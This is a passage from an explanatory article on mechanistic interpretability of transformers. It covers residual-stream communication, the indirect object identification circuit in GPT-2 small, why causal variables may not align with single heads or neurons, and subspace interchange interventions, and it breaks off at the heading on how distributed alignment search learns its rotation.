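# Do causal variables match transformer components? Subspace methods for tracing communication in the residual stream

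## How components communicate through the residual stream

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by an algorithm a person can follow. Anyone with the weights can compute every number inside the network on any input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that these low-level facts account for everything the network does but don't give people an understanding of it. Researchers can give a more useful explanation by naming a few quantities, such as "which name came first", and stating how each depends on the others. They then have to show where in the network each quantity is located.

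The obvious places to look for causal variables in a transformer are the components its architecture defines: attention heads, MLP layers and single MLP neurons. Each layer passes information to later layers through a shared vector, the residual stream, and the structure of that vector limits what a component can pass on and pick up.

### A running sum

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Researchers in the field often study GPT-2 small, a model with about 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Each of its 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network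 that processes each position separately.

At every token position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as the embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the text. Each head and each MLP then computes a vector of its own and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. For GPT-2 small, at any one position:

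final stream = embedding + outputs of 144 heads + outputs of 12 MLP layers

A head in layer 9 reads the same kind of sum, taken only over what comes before that layer. Multiplying the final stream by the unembedding matrix gives the logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that each component makes its own additive contribution to each logit, because multiplication distributes over addition. Layer normalisation complicates this by recentring the vector and rescaling it by an input-dependent amount before each component reads the stream, and again before the unembedding. Analysts usually treat that scale as a constant and fold the rest of the step into the neighbouring weights.

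Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component adds its negative, so a head in layer 3 can directly affect one in layer 7. The stream's 768 coordinates also have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model with identical behaviour. A single coordinate is therefore a poor candidate for a meaningful unit. An MLP neuron is a better candidate. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with one fixed vector, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a second fixed vector scaled by the result. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the neuron activations would change the computation.

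### What one head can read and write

An attention head makes two separable choices: which earlier positions to take information from, and what to take. Four weight matrices settle them. In GPT-2 small, W_Q, W_K and W_V (query, key and value) each have the shape 768 × 64, and the output matrix W_O has the shape 64 × 768. If x_i is the stream at position i, written as a row, then the head computes

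score(i, j) = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √64

output(i) = Σ a_ij · x_j W_V W_O, summed over positions j up to i

where the attention weights a_ij are the scores after softmax, so that they add up to 1. The matrices enter only as two products. The QK matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ, decides which tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix, W_V W_O, decides what it copies from them. Both have the shape 768 × 768, but both squeeze everything through 64 numbers on the way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, use exactly this property to narrow their search for what heads exchange: a 768 × 768 matrix could in principle have rank 768, and these have rank 64.

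Each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and its queries, keys and values each read from a 64-dimensional subspace of their own. The twelve heads in a layer can together write to the whole stream, since 12 × 64 = 768, but only if their subspaces do not overlap, which the architecture does not enforce. Across the whole model, overlap is unavoidable because the 144 heads have 144 × 64 = 9,216 output dimensions in total, all added into the same 768.

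### Directions, projections and null spaces

Talk of "parts" of the stream needs some linear algebra, and two or three dimensions are enough to show it.

A direction is a vector of length 1, for example v = (0.6, 0.8) in the plane. The dot product of an activation a = (2, 1) with v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the projection of a onto v is 2v = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to v, so we can change how much of v the activation contains without changing the remainder. A set of directions spans a subspace, which consists of all their weighted sums. In three dimensions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the horizontal plane, and the projection of (3, 4, 5) onto that plane is (3, 4, 0).

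The null space of a matrix holds the directions that the matrix maps to zero. For example, the map that turns (x, y, z) into (x + y, z) sends (1, −1, 0) to (0, 0). Adding five times that vector to (3, 4, 5) gives (8, −1, 5), and the map sends both inputs to (7, 5). The output depends on both x and y, but it stays the same when one increases and the other decreases by the same amount. Checking coordinates one at a time would miss this. The value matrix of a head in GPT-2 small maps 768 dimensions to 64, so its null space has at least 704 dimensions.

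Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into pieces, each of which reads one direction, scales it, and writes one direction. The map from (x, y) to (3x + 4y, 0.8x − 0.6y) has two pieces. One reads (0.6, 0.8), multiplies by 5 and writes along (1, 0); the other reads (0.8, −0.6), multiplies by 1 and writes along (0, 1). The input directions are at right angles to each other, as are the output directions, and the multipliers 5 and 1 are the singular values. For the activation (2, 1) from above, the first piece gives (10, 0) and the second gives (0, 1), which add up to the full map's output, (10, 1). Setting the smaller singular value to zero would put (0.8, −0.6) in the null space. A head's OV matrix has at most 64 pieces, and each can be studied separately from the others.

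### Three routes from one head to another

A later head can read only the part of an earlier head's output that lies outside the null space of the matrix it reads with. Each head reads with three matrices (query, key and value), so the earlier head can affect the later one by three routes. Elhage and colleagues compute a composition score from the weights to measure how much the earlier head's output overlaps with what the later head reads.

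In query composition, the earlier head writes to the position where the later head will write its output, which changes the later head's query. In key composition, the earlier head writes to a position the later head might attend to, which changes how well that position's key matches the query. Both change the later head's attention pattern. Value composition leaves the pattern unchanged but changes the information the later head moves, which includes what the earlier head wrote at the attended position. Two heads linked by value composition behave much like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices.

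Induction heads are the best-known example of key composition. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, and later A again. A previous-token head adds information about A to the stream at B's position. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to B and raises the logit of B as the next token. Without the previous-token head, the stream at B's position would contain no information about the token before B.

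### Causal variables and interchange interventions

To test a claim about what a component's output means, researchers first write the claim as a causal model: a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from others. Geiger and colleagues work through a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their high-level model has four input variables (one for each shape), two intermediate variables ("the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches"), and an output variable that compares the two intermediate ones. The intermediate variables are causal variables because each is a quantity in a proposed account of the computation, and changing its value changes the answer.

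*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes an arithmetic example. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the variable "carry" is 1 and the sum is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Setting the carry in 17 + 25 to its value in 30 + 47 makes the causal model return 32. This gives a distinctive prediction, because 17 + 25 would not normally produce that answer. If some part of a language model holds the carry, then replacing that part's value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the language model output 32 too.

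This is an interchange intervention, which much of the literature calls activation patching. The input whose run the experimenter alters is the base, and the input that supplies the replacement is the source. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the procedure on a whole component with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on the source, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the output of one component, such as a head.
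2. Run the model on the base, "The Colosseum is in", and replace that component's output with the stored vector.
3. Let all later layers compute as usual, and see whether the prediction moves from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. A stronger test repeats the swap over many pairs of inputs and checks whether each result matches the causal model's prediction for the same swap. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For the shapes task, Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four hidden neurons hold one intermediate variable and four others hold the second. With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs, and the network agrees with the causal model on all of them because they designed it to, whereas a trained network isn't guaranteed to agree.

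The replacement values come from a real run of the model, which is an advantage over adding noise or setting an output to zero. But swapping a whole component replaces every variable it carries. If a head's output holds two variables, the experiment cannot separate their effects unless the inputs differ in only one of them. Makelov and colleagues give this as a reason to replace only a subspace rather than a whole component.

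### The indirect object identification circuit

The most closely studied example of components passing information to each other comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced as a test case in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Other prompts and ways of scoring give lower figures. Mueller and colleagues report 92% when the model has to produce the name as its most probable next token, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

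A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps by working backwards from the logits. Their tool, path patching, is an interchange intervention with a restricted reach. It replaces one head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but holds all other heads at their original values, so that the change reaches only a chosen receiver by a direct route. (Heads go by layer and number, both counted from zero: 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.)

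In the last step, three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) raise the answer's logit the most. From the final token, these name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. They copy what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name's position through the OV matrix of one of these heads and then to the logits, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

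To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries and identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads also act at the final token, and they attend mainly to the second "John". Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

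The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on what earlier heads wrote at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads, including 0.1 and 3.0, attend from that position to the first "John". Two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token just after the first "John", using the output of previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. The circuit therefore contains all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads feed into the keys of the induction heads, the duplicate-token and induction heads feed into the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads feed into the queries of the name movers.

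The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It kept 87% of the original logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. This is good evidence that the main route runs through the circuit's heads, but weaker evidence that the account is complete. Removing all three name movers from the intact model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits. Wang and colleagues did little analysis of the MLPs, although the model fails at the task when the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

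The link between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers is where the mapping from variables to components becomes difficult. "Avoid John" could travel in two forms: as the name itself, or as the place where the repeated name first stood. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the output of all four S-inhibition heads with values from altered sentences. A source such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name and reverses its position. Making Mary the giver in that sentence restores the position and reverses the name. The base sentence stayed the same throughout, and they recorded how far the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John":

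| Repeated name in the source | Same position as in the base | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone makes the model rank the wrong name higher, while reversing the name alone only halves the margin. Let S_pos be 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and let S_tok be 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Then 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok predicts the margins in the table with an average error of 7% of the original margin. The position signal probably doesn't encode the absolute position of the first "John", because lengthening the text before the names made no difference (3.57 against 3.56). Wang and colleagues suspect it mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences.

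These numbers are good evidence for two causal variables with nearly additive effects. They don't show which head carries which variable, since all four heads changed together. Mueller and colleagues tried every assignment of whole heads to the two variables. The best assignment put position in 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name in 8.10, but assigning each variable to features within the heads' outputs gave a closer match. Merullo and colleagues found a further complication in 8.10, the supposed name head. By setting its output to different points along a single direction, they could switch whether the name mover avoided the first or second name, whatever the names were.

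MIB and the competition that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes both treat finding circuits and finding variables as separate problems with separate scores. A circuit for IOI lists the heads that matter for the task, but it does not show whether the position of the repeated name is encoded in one of those heads, in several, or in a direction they share.

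## Why a variable may not match a single head or neuron

The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on both the position and the identity of the repeated name, but whole heads match these two variables less closely than features within the heads' outputs do. A match between variables and components can fail in four ways:

- One component serves several variables.
- One variable extends over several components.
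- Other components compensate when an experimenter removes one.
- A component's role depends on the prompt or on which other components are active.

An experiment that only removes heads and records the damage cannot tell these cases apart.

### Which axes the architecture favours

The residual stream's coordinates have no special status, so a concept need not line up with any one of them. If the model encodes a concept along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the concept changes both coordinates, and each coordinate can mix it with other concepts. Concepts in the outputs of heads and MLP layers need not line up with single coordinates either, since the model adds these outputs directly to the stream.

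The axes do matter inside an MLP layer. The nonlinear function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Because the result depends on which axes ReLU is applied along, researchers call the neurons' axes a privileged basis.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how the choice of basis affects circuit size in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They looked for the units that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average values. Circuits made of neuron activations were about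 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Those outputs are a fixed linear function of the activations, and Arora and colleagues attribute the difference in size to the neurons' privileged basis.

MLP neurons are only a partial exception. The nonlinear function favors the use of individual neurons during training, but each neuron need not represent a single concept.

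### More features than dimensions

A network may also have more concepts to represent than it has neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used toy models to develop the superposition hypothesis, under which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean".

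For example, a two-dimensional space can hold three features that point along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A later component reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the component correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their actual strength.

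*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once and the network can tolerate some interference. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on only 0.01%. This makes rare features good candidates for superposition, but frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with those of other features.

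In the example, the first coordinate is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it responds to all three. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text.

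A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles, yet each coordinate responds to both. A method that looks for variables by rotating activation space could separate these two features completely, but it couldn't give three features in the same plane an axis each.

### One head with several functions

A head in GPT-2 small writes to 64 dimensions, so it has room for more than one variable. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 90% of the model's heads have several unrelated roles. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, on the concatenated outputs of all 12 heads in a layer, taken before the output matrix. Each learned direction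 therefore contains a 64-number slice for each head. A head's share of a direction is the vector length of its slice divided by the sum of the vector lengths of all 12 slices.

The estimate that 90% of heads do several things depends on human interpretation. For each of the 144 heads, people read the texts that most activated the ten directions in which the head had the largest share. In samples of 30 directions per layer, they could interpret about 80% on average. This is decent evidence that most heads do several things, but the exact percentage is less certain.

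Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead divide heads along directions that come from the weights. They apply SVD to each head's QK and OV matrices and to the input and output matrices of each MLP layer, after folding the bias terms into the matrices. Piece k of a matrix has the input direction u_k, the singular value σ_k and the output direction v_k. They then learn a mask value m_k between 0 and 1 for every piece:

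masked output = Σ_k [m_k x + (1 − m_k) x_corrupt] u_k σ_k v_kᵀ

Here x is the input on the original prompt and x_corrupt is the input on a slightly altered prompt that calls for a different answer. A piece with a mask value of 1 works normally, and one with a value of 0 receives only the altered input. For QK matrices, the mask scales the pieces without mixing in the altered input, because a second set of attention scores would interfere with the first inside the softmax.

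The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

loss = KL(p ‖ p_masked) + λ Σ_k |m_k|

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when they are identical. The second term penalises every mask value above zero. A direction keeps a high mask value only if lowering it would increase the KL divergence more than it would reduce the penalty.

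Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on three tasks, the first of which was IOI. In the second, Greater-Than, the model completes prompts like "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", where any two digits above 14 are correct. In the third, it has to supply the right pronoun after "So David is a really great friend, isn't". The researchers counted a direction as kept if its mask value exceeded 0.01.

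| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match with full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 77% |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | 33% |
| Gender pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 86% |

On IOI and pronouns, a small share of the directions reproduces most of the behaviour, though IOI accuracy drops by nine points. The Greater-Than result is much weaker. The masked model matches the original's output in only a third of cases, although a different output can still be a correct year. The table shows that a task uses a small part of each component. This is necessary for a head to serve several separate functions, but the table doesn't show whether the discarded directions are used for anything else.

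Ahmad and colleagues examined the QK matrix of head 9.6, one of the IOI name movers, and assigned functions to three of its directions. Direction 1 detects the start of the sequence, scoring the first token 20 to 25 times higher than later ones. Direction 7 separates names from actions. Names such as "Kevin" score 3.52 on average, and words such as "gave" score −4.44. Direction 28 picks out named people, especially at their first mention. The first "Kevin" scores 5.22 and the second 2.07. Direction 28 has a mask value of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for direction 1 and 0.64 for direction 7.

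These labels are approximate. The word "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85 on direction 28, higher than the second "Kevin". Directions 7 and 28 are orthogonal but both respond to names, so orthogonality doesn't guarantee independent functions. None of the three directions corresponds to the position or identity of the repeated name, which are the variables that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The closest match is in another name mover, 9.9, where a name's second mention scores 2.31 points lower than its first on direction 16.

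A plausible-looking pattern may also have no effect on the task. In head 6.9, one direction gave the decisive year token its highest score in 83.3% of Greater-Than prompts, yet its mask value fell almost to zero. A large singular value doesn't reliably show that a direction matters to the task either. In head 11.7, the direction with a singular value of 22.07 favours words like "her" and "herself", but the masks discard it on the pronoun task because it is about equally active for men and women.

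In the most direct causal test, which used the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of gender-related OV directions with the averages for the opposite gender. This changed "he" to "she" in 83.5% of cases, but "she" to "he" in only 4.7%. Reversing every answer also required amplifying the directions, by a factor of two for "he" and five for "she". The swap without amplification, which worked well only from "he" to "she", is better evidence of how the model normally operates.

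Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They tested only GPT-2 small on standard tasks and analysed each matrix separately. Their masks can scale the singular directions but not rotate them, so a variable that lies between two directions would be hard to isolate. They also say the method doesn't establish a causal role for each direction.

### One function across several heads

The opposite mismatch occurs when a function is spread across several heads. He et al. call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons. To look for it in Pythia-160M, an open language model with 12 heads in each layer, they trained a replacement for each attention layer to reproduce the original layer's output. Each replacement has about 6,000 narrow heads, of which only 64 are active at any token, and each narrow head writes along a single direction. They then calculated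 how much each original head contributed to each narrow one.

About half of the narrow heads drew at least 90% of their output from one original head. A quarter needed two original heads to reach that level, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. He and colleagues say elsewhere that about 25% of units are spread out, which matches the share that needed three or more. One narrow head, which performs induction for the word "you", draws its output almost equally from original heads 5.0 and 5.7.

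These proportions describe the units the replacement learned, which may differ from those the original model uses. In one comparison, the replacement left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained. This rose to 12.4% when He and colleagues forced it to use the original heads' query and key weights, so part of its accuracy came from attention patterns that those weights don't produce.

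A toy experiment suggests that heads might share work when there are too few of them. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes small transformers that learn several regression tasks at once. With two heads available per task, each task got its own pair. With three heads for two tasks, all three contributed to both, so the shortage produced both mismatches together.

Comparing heads only by their average attention patterns can miss this kind of sharing, because the heads may look like copies of one another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports second-layer heads whose attention patterns are the same on average but quite different on individual sequences. The heads' effects also did not simply add up, which the paper treats as preliminary evidence that they work in superposition.

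### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers from the IOI circuit, other heads made up for most of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces this compensation to two kinds of later heads. Backup heads copy names, and attend more to the correct name once the name movers are gone. Negative heads normally lower the logit of a name they attend to, but after the removal they attend less to the correct name and so suppress it less.

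Compensation also occurs outside IOI. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it on ordinary text in several model families. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. For example, if the replacement removes a direct contribution of about 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for about 0.3.

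In tests over a million tokens, Pythia-1B compensated for the removal of many heads, especially in later layers. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of this compensation involves no other head or neuron. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If removing a head shortens the stream, this divisor gets smaller and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for 30% of the compensation. They isolated the effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no other component comes after the heads. On the tokens where head 11.2 contributed most, replacing its output reduced the divisor 90.66% of the time.

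A small drop in performance is therefore poor evidence that a head carries no variable, and equally poor evidence that a second head carries the same variable. Interchange interventions can have this problem too, because they take replacement values from real runs of the model, as Rushing and Nanda did.

### Roles that depend on the prompt and on other heads

Even when no component has been removed, a head may matter in one setting and not in another. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a head in a four-layer transformer that serves different functions in different contexts. Removing such a head shows that it is important, but not which function made it important.

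In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested how far heads depend on one another in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave every head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and adjusted all the gates together to make the correct text as probable as possible. They did this twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once towards 0. They call a head facilitating if its gate stays high despite the push towards 0, interfering if its gate stays low despite the push towards 1, and irrelevant if its gate follows the push both times.

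When Nam and colleagues switched heads off, the effects were as the scores predicted: removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, and removing interfering heads made it more probable. But the scores changed from one fit to the next. Over ten fits per task, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once, but few were in all ten. On syntax questions, between 68% and 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, depending on the model, but only 0.7% to 1.5% were facilitating in every fit. Results were steadier on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads were facilitating in every fit.

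Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The first conclusion follows directly from the data. The second is true if "role" means the head's importance, but the head may still compute the same thing each time. If two heads supply the same information, one fit may keep the first head and another fit may keep the second, even though neither head's computation has changed.

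Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give good reason to take this simpler explanation seriously in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits differed in their connections, even between repeats under the same conditions. Yet circuits found with rare tokens worked on common ones and vice versa, and interchange interventions showed that the circuits' internal representations were interchangeable. Circuits can therefore differ because the search method selects arbitrarily among equivalent parts of the model.

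Nam and colleagues found clearer evidence that the heads a model uses depend on the prompt when they compared two prompt formats for the same task. One gave ten examples of, say, singular and plural words, and the other gave a written instruction and one example. They fitted gates on five other tasks to disable one format while preserving the other, then tested the gates on the singular–plural task. Gates that disabled instructions reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% on instruction prompts, but only from 98% to 92% on example prompts. Gates that disabled examples reduced accuracy to 0% on example prompts and to 21% on instruction prompts. The model uses partly different heads for the two formats, and the overlap varies by task.

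### The case for heads and neurons

Researchers have practical reasons to start with components. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a model has finitely many heads and neurons, which an experimenter can test one by one without fitting anything. Activation space has infinitely many directions, and finding a useful one requires labelled data, a hypothesis about the computation or another learned model, any of which can introduce errors.

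Some roles do fit single heads, such as attending to the previous token and induction. He et al. argue that many functions don't sit in individual heads, but they note that induction mostly does. When they measured each head's contribution to induction in Pythia-160M, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and the next highest scored 0.89. The even split for "you" shows that the fit is imperfect for some tokens.

Heads that seem to represent the same variable can also turn out to represent partly different ones. For example, models often contain several induction heads that seem to do the same job. Kissane and colleagues found that some mainly respond when a long stretch of text matches an earlier one, while others generally respond to short matches.

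The strongest evidence on neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, who used an improved method of ranking units and needed only about 200 of a model's more than 450,000 neurons for subject–verb agreement. Keeping those neurons preserved almost all of the logit difference between the verb forms, and replacing their activations with averages removed almost all of it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance.

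They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting just one neuron in the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

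This is a good argument for describing MLP computation in terms of neurons, but the variables don't each match a single neuron. The hand-picked set has two neurons for "Texas", and the "say Austin" group includes a neuron for words ending in "un". Changing the "state" group left the model's top prediction unchanged.

Circuits of whole components can also predict behaviour well, as the IOI circuit does. In all but the smallest of Bayat Makou and colleagues' five models, a core of connections shared by most circuits recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance. But they warn that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only those in the circuit, can raise measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A high score for a set of whole components may therefore come partly from connections outside the circuit. Even an accurate circuit doesn't show that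 each component holds one variable.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a researcher claims that a single head holds the carry in addition. Replacing the head's output in 17 + 25 with its output in 30 + 47, which has no carry, should then change the answer from 42 to 32. The same kind of replacement should work for many pairs of sums, and for sums written in words as well as digits if the claim covers both.

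An answer of 37 would count against the claim, because the head would have transferred the source's units digit (7) as well as its carry. If the answer stays at 42, the head may hold only part of the variable, and replacing it together with a second head might produce 32. Later heads might also be compensating for the swap, which the researcher can check by holding them at their values from the original run. If the swap works when numbers are written as digits but fails when they are written as words, the head's role depends on the prompt.

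Attention patterns and removal experiments can suggest which heads to test, but they can't show whether the carry aligns with one. If replacing a subspace, either a few directions within the head or a few shared by several heads, produces 32 more reliably than replacing the whole head does, then the carry doesn't align with the head. The researcher has to make this comparison on new sums, because there are vastly more subspaces to search than the 144 heads, so a search over subspaces is more likely to find one that works by chance.

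## Learning which subspace carries a variable

To change a component's output along only a few directions, a researcher splits the output vector into the part that lies along those directions and the rest, replaces the first part, and adds the two back together. This takes a few lines of linear algebra if the subspace is known. Finding the right subspace is harder, and distributed alignment search (DAS) does it by gradient descent.

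### Replacing part of an activation

Suppose a researcher suspects that a direction v carries the variable. They run the model on the base and source inputs and take the dot product of each activation with v, which gives two numbers, p_base and p_source. Makelov and colleagues write the patched activation as

act_patched = act_base + (p_source − p_base) v

In the earlier example, v = (0.6, 0.8) and the base activation is (2, 1). If the source activation is (5, 0), the dot products with v are 2 for the base and 3 for the source, so the patched activation is (2, 1) + (3 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8). Its dot product with v is 3, as in the source, and it has the same remainder as the base, (0.8, −0.6).

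A variable may need more than one direction. The general form uses an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the whole space without stretching it, so that the chosen subspace lies along the first k coordinates. The researcher rotates both activations, copies the first k coordinates from source to base, and rotates back:

act_patched = R⁻¹ (coordinates 1 to k of R act_source, remaining coordinates of R act_base)

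Only the k rows of R that span the subspace affect the result. If V is the matrix made of those rows, the same intervention is

act_patched = act_base + Vᵀ (V act_source − V act_base)

With k = 1, this is the formula for a single direction. Any other k orthogonal directions with the same span give the same patched activation, so a successful swap is evidence about the subspace as a whole, not about any one row of V. If two variables have orthogonal subspaces, the researcher can set each from a different source.

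### A network that computes AND

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the idea with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and decides whether both are true. The causal model has two intermediate variables: V1 copies the first input and V2 copies the second. The network has two hidden units:

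h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, which counts as "true" if it is above 0

The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is just the input rotated by 20 degrees. The network gets all four inputs right:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
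| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The natural match of h1 to V1 and h2 to V2 fails because h2 also depends on the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting V1 to its source value in the causal model makes both variables true, so the answer should change to "true". In the network, replacing h1 with its source value gives hidden values of 0.60 and 0.94 and an output of −0.26, which is still "false" because h2 kept its base value.

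Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates:

y1 = 0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2 = x1

y2 = −0.34 h1 + 0.94 h2 = x2

The base is now (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing y1 gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. The output is then 0.08, or "true". The one-direction formula gives the same result with v = (0.94, 0.34), p_base = 0 and p_source = 1. Since y1 and y2 equal the two inputs, swapping either one agrees with the causal model on every pair of inputs.

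Although h1 is the wrong guess, replacing it gives the answer the causal model predicts on 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs (94%), all except the pair above. Most of the pairs are easy because the swap should not change the base answer. Replacing h1 gives the right answer on three of the four pairs where the answer should change.

### How DAS learns the rotation

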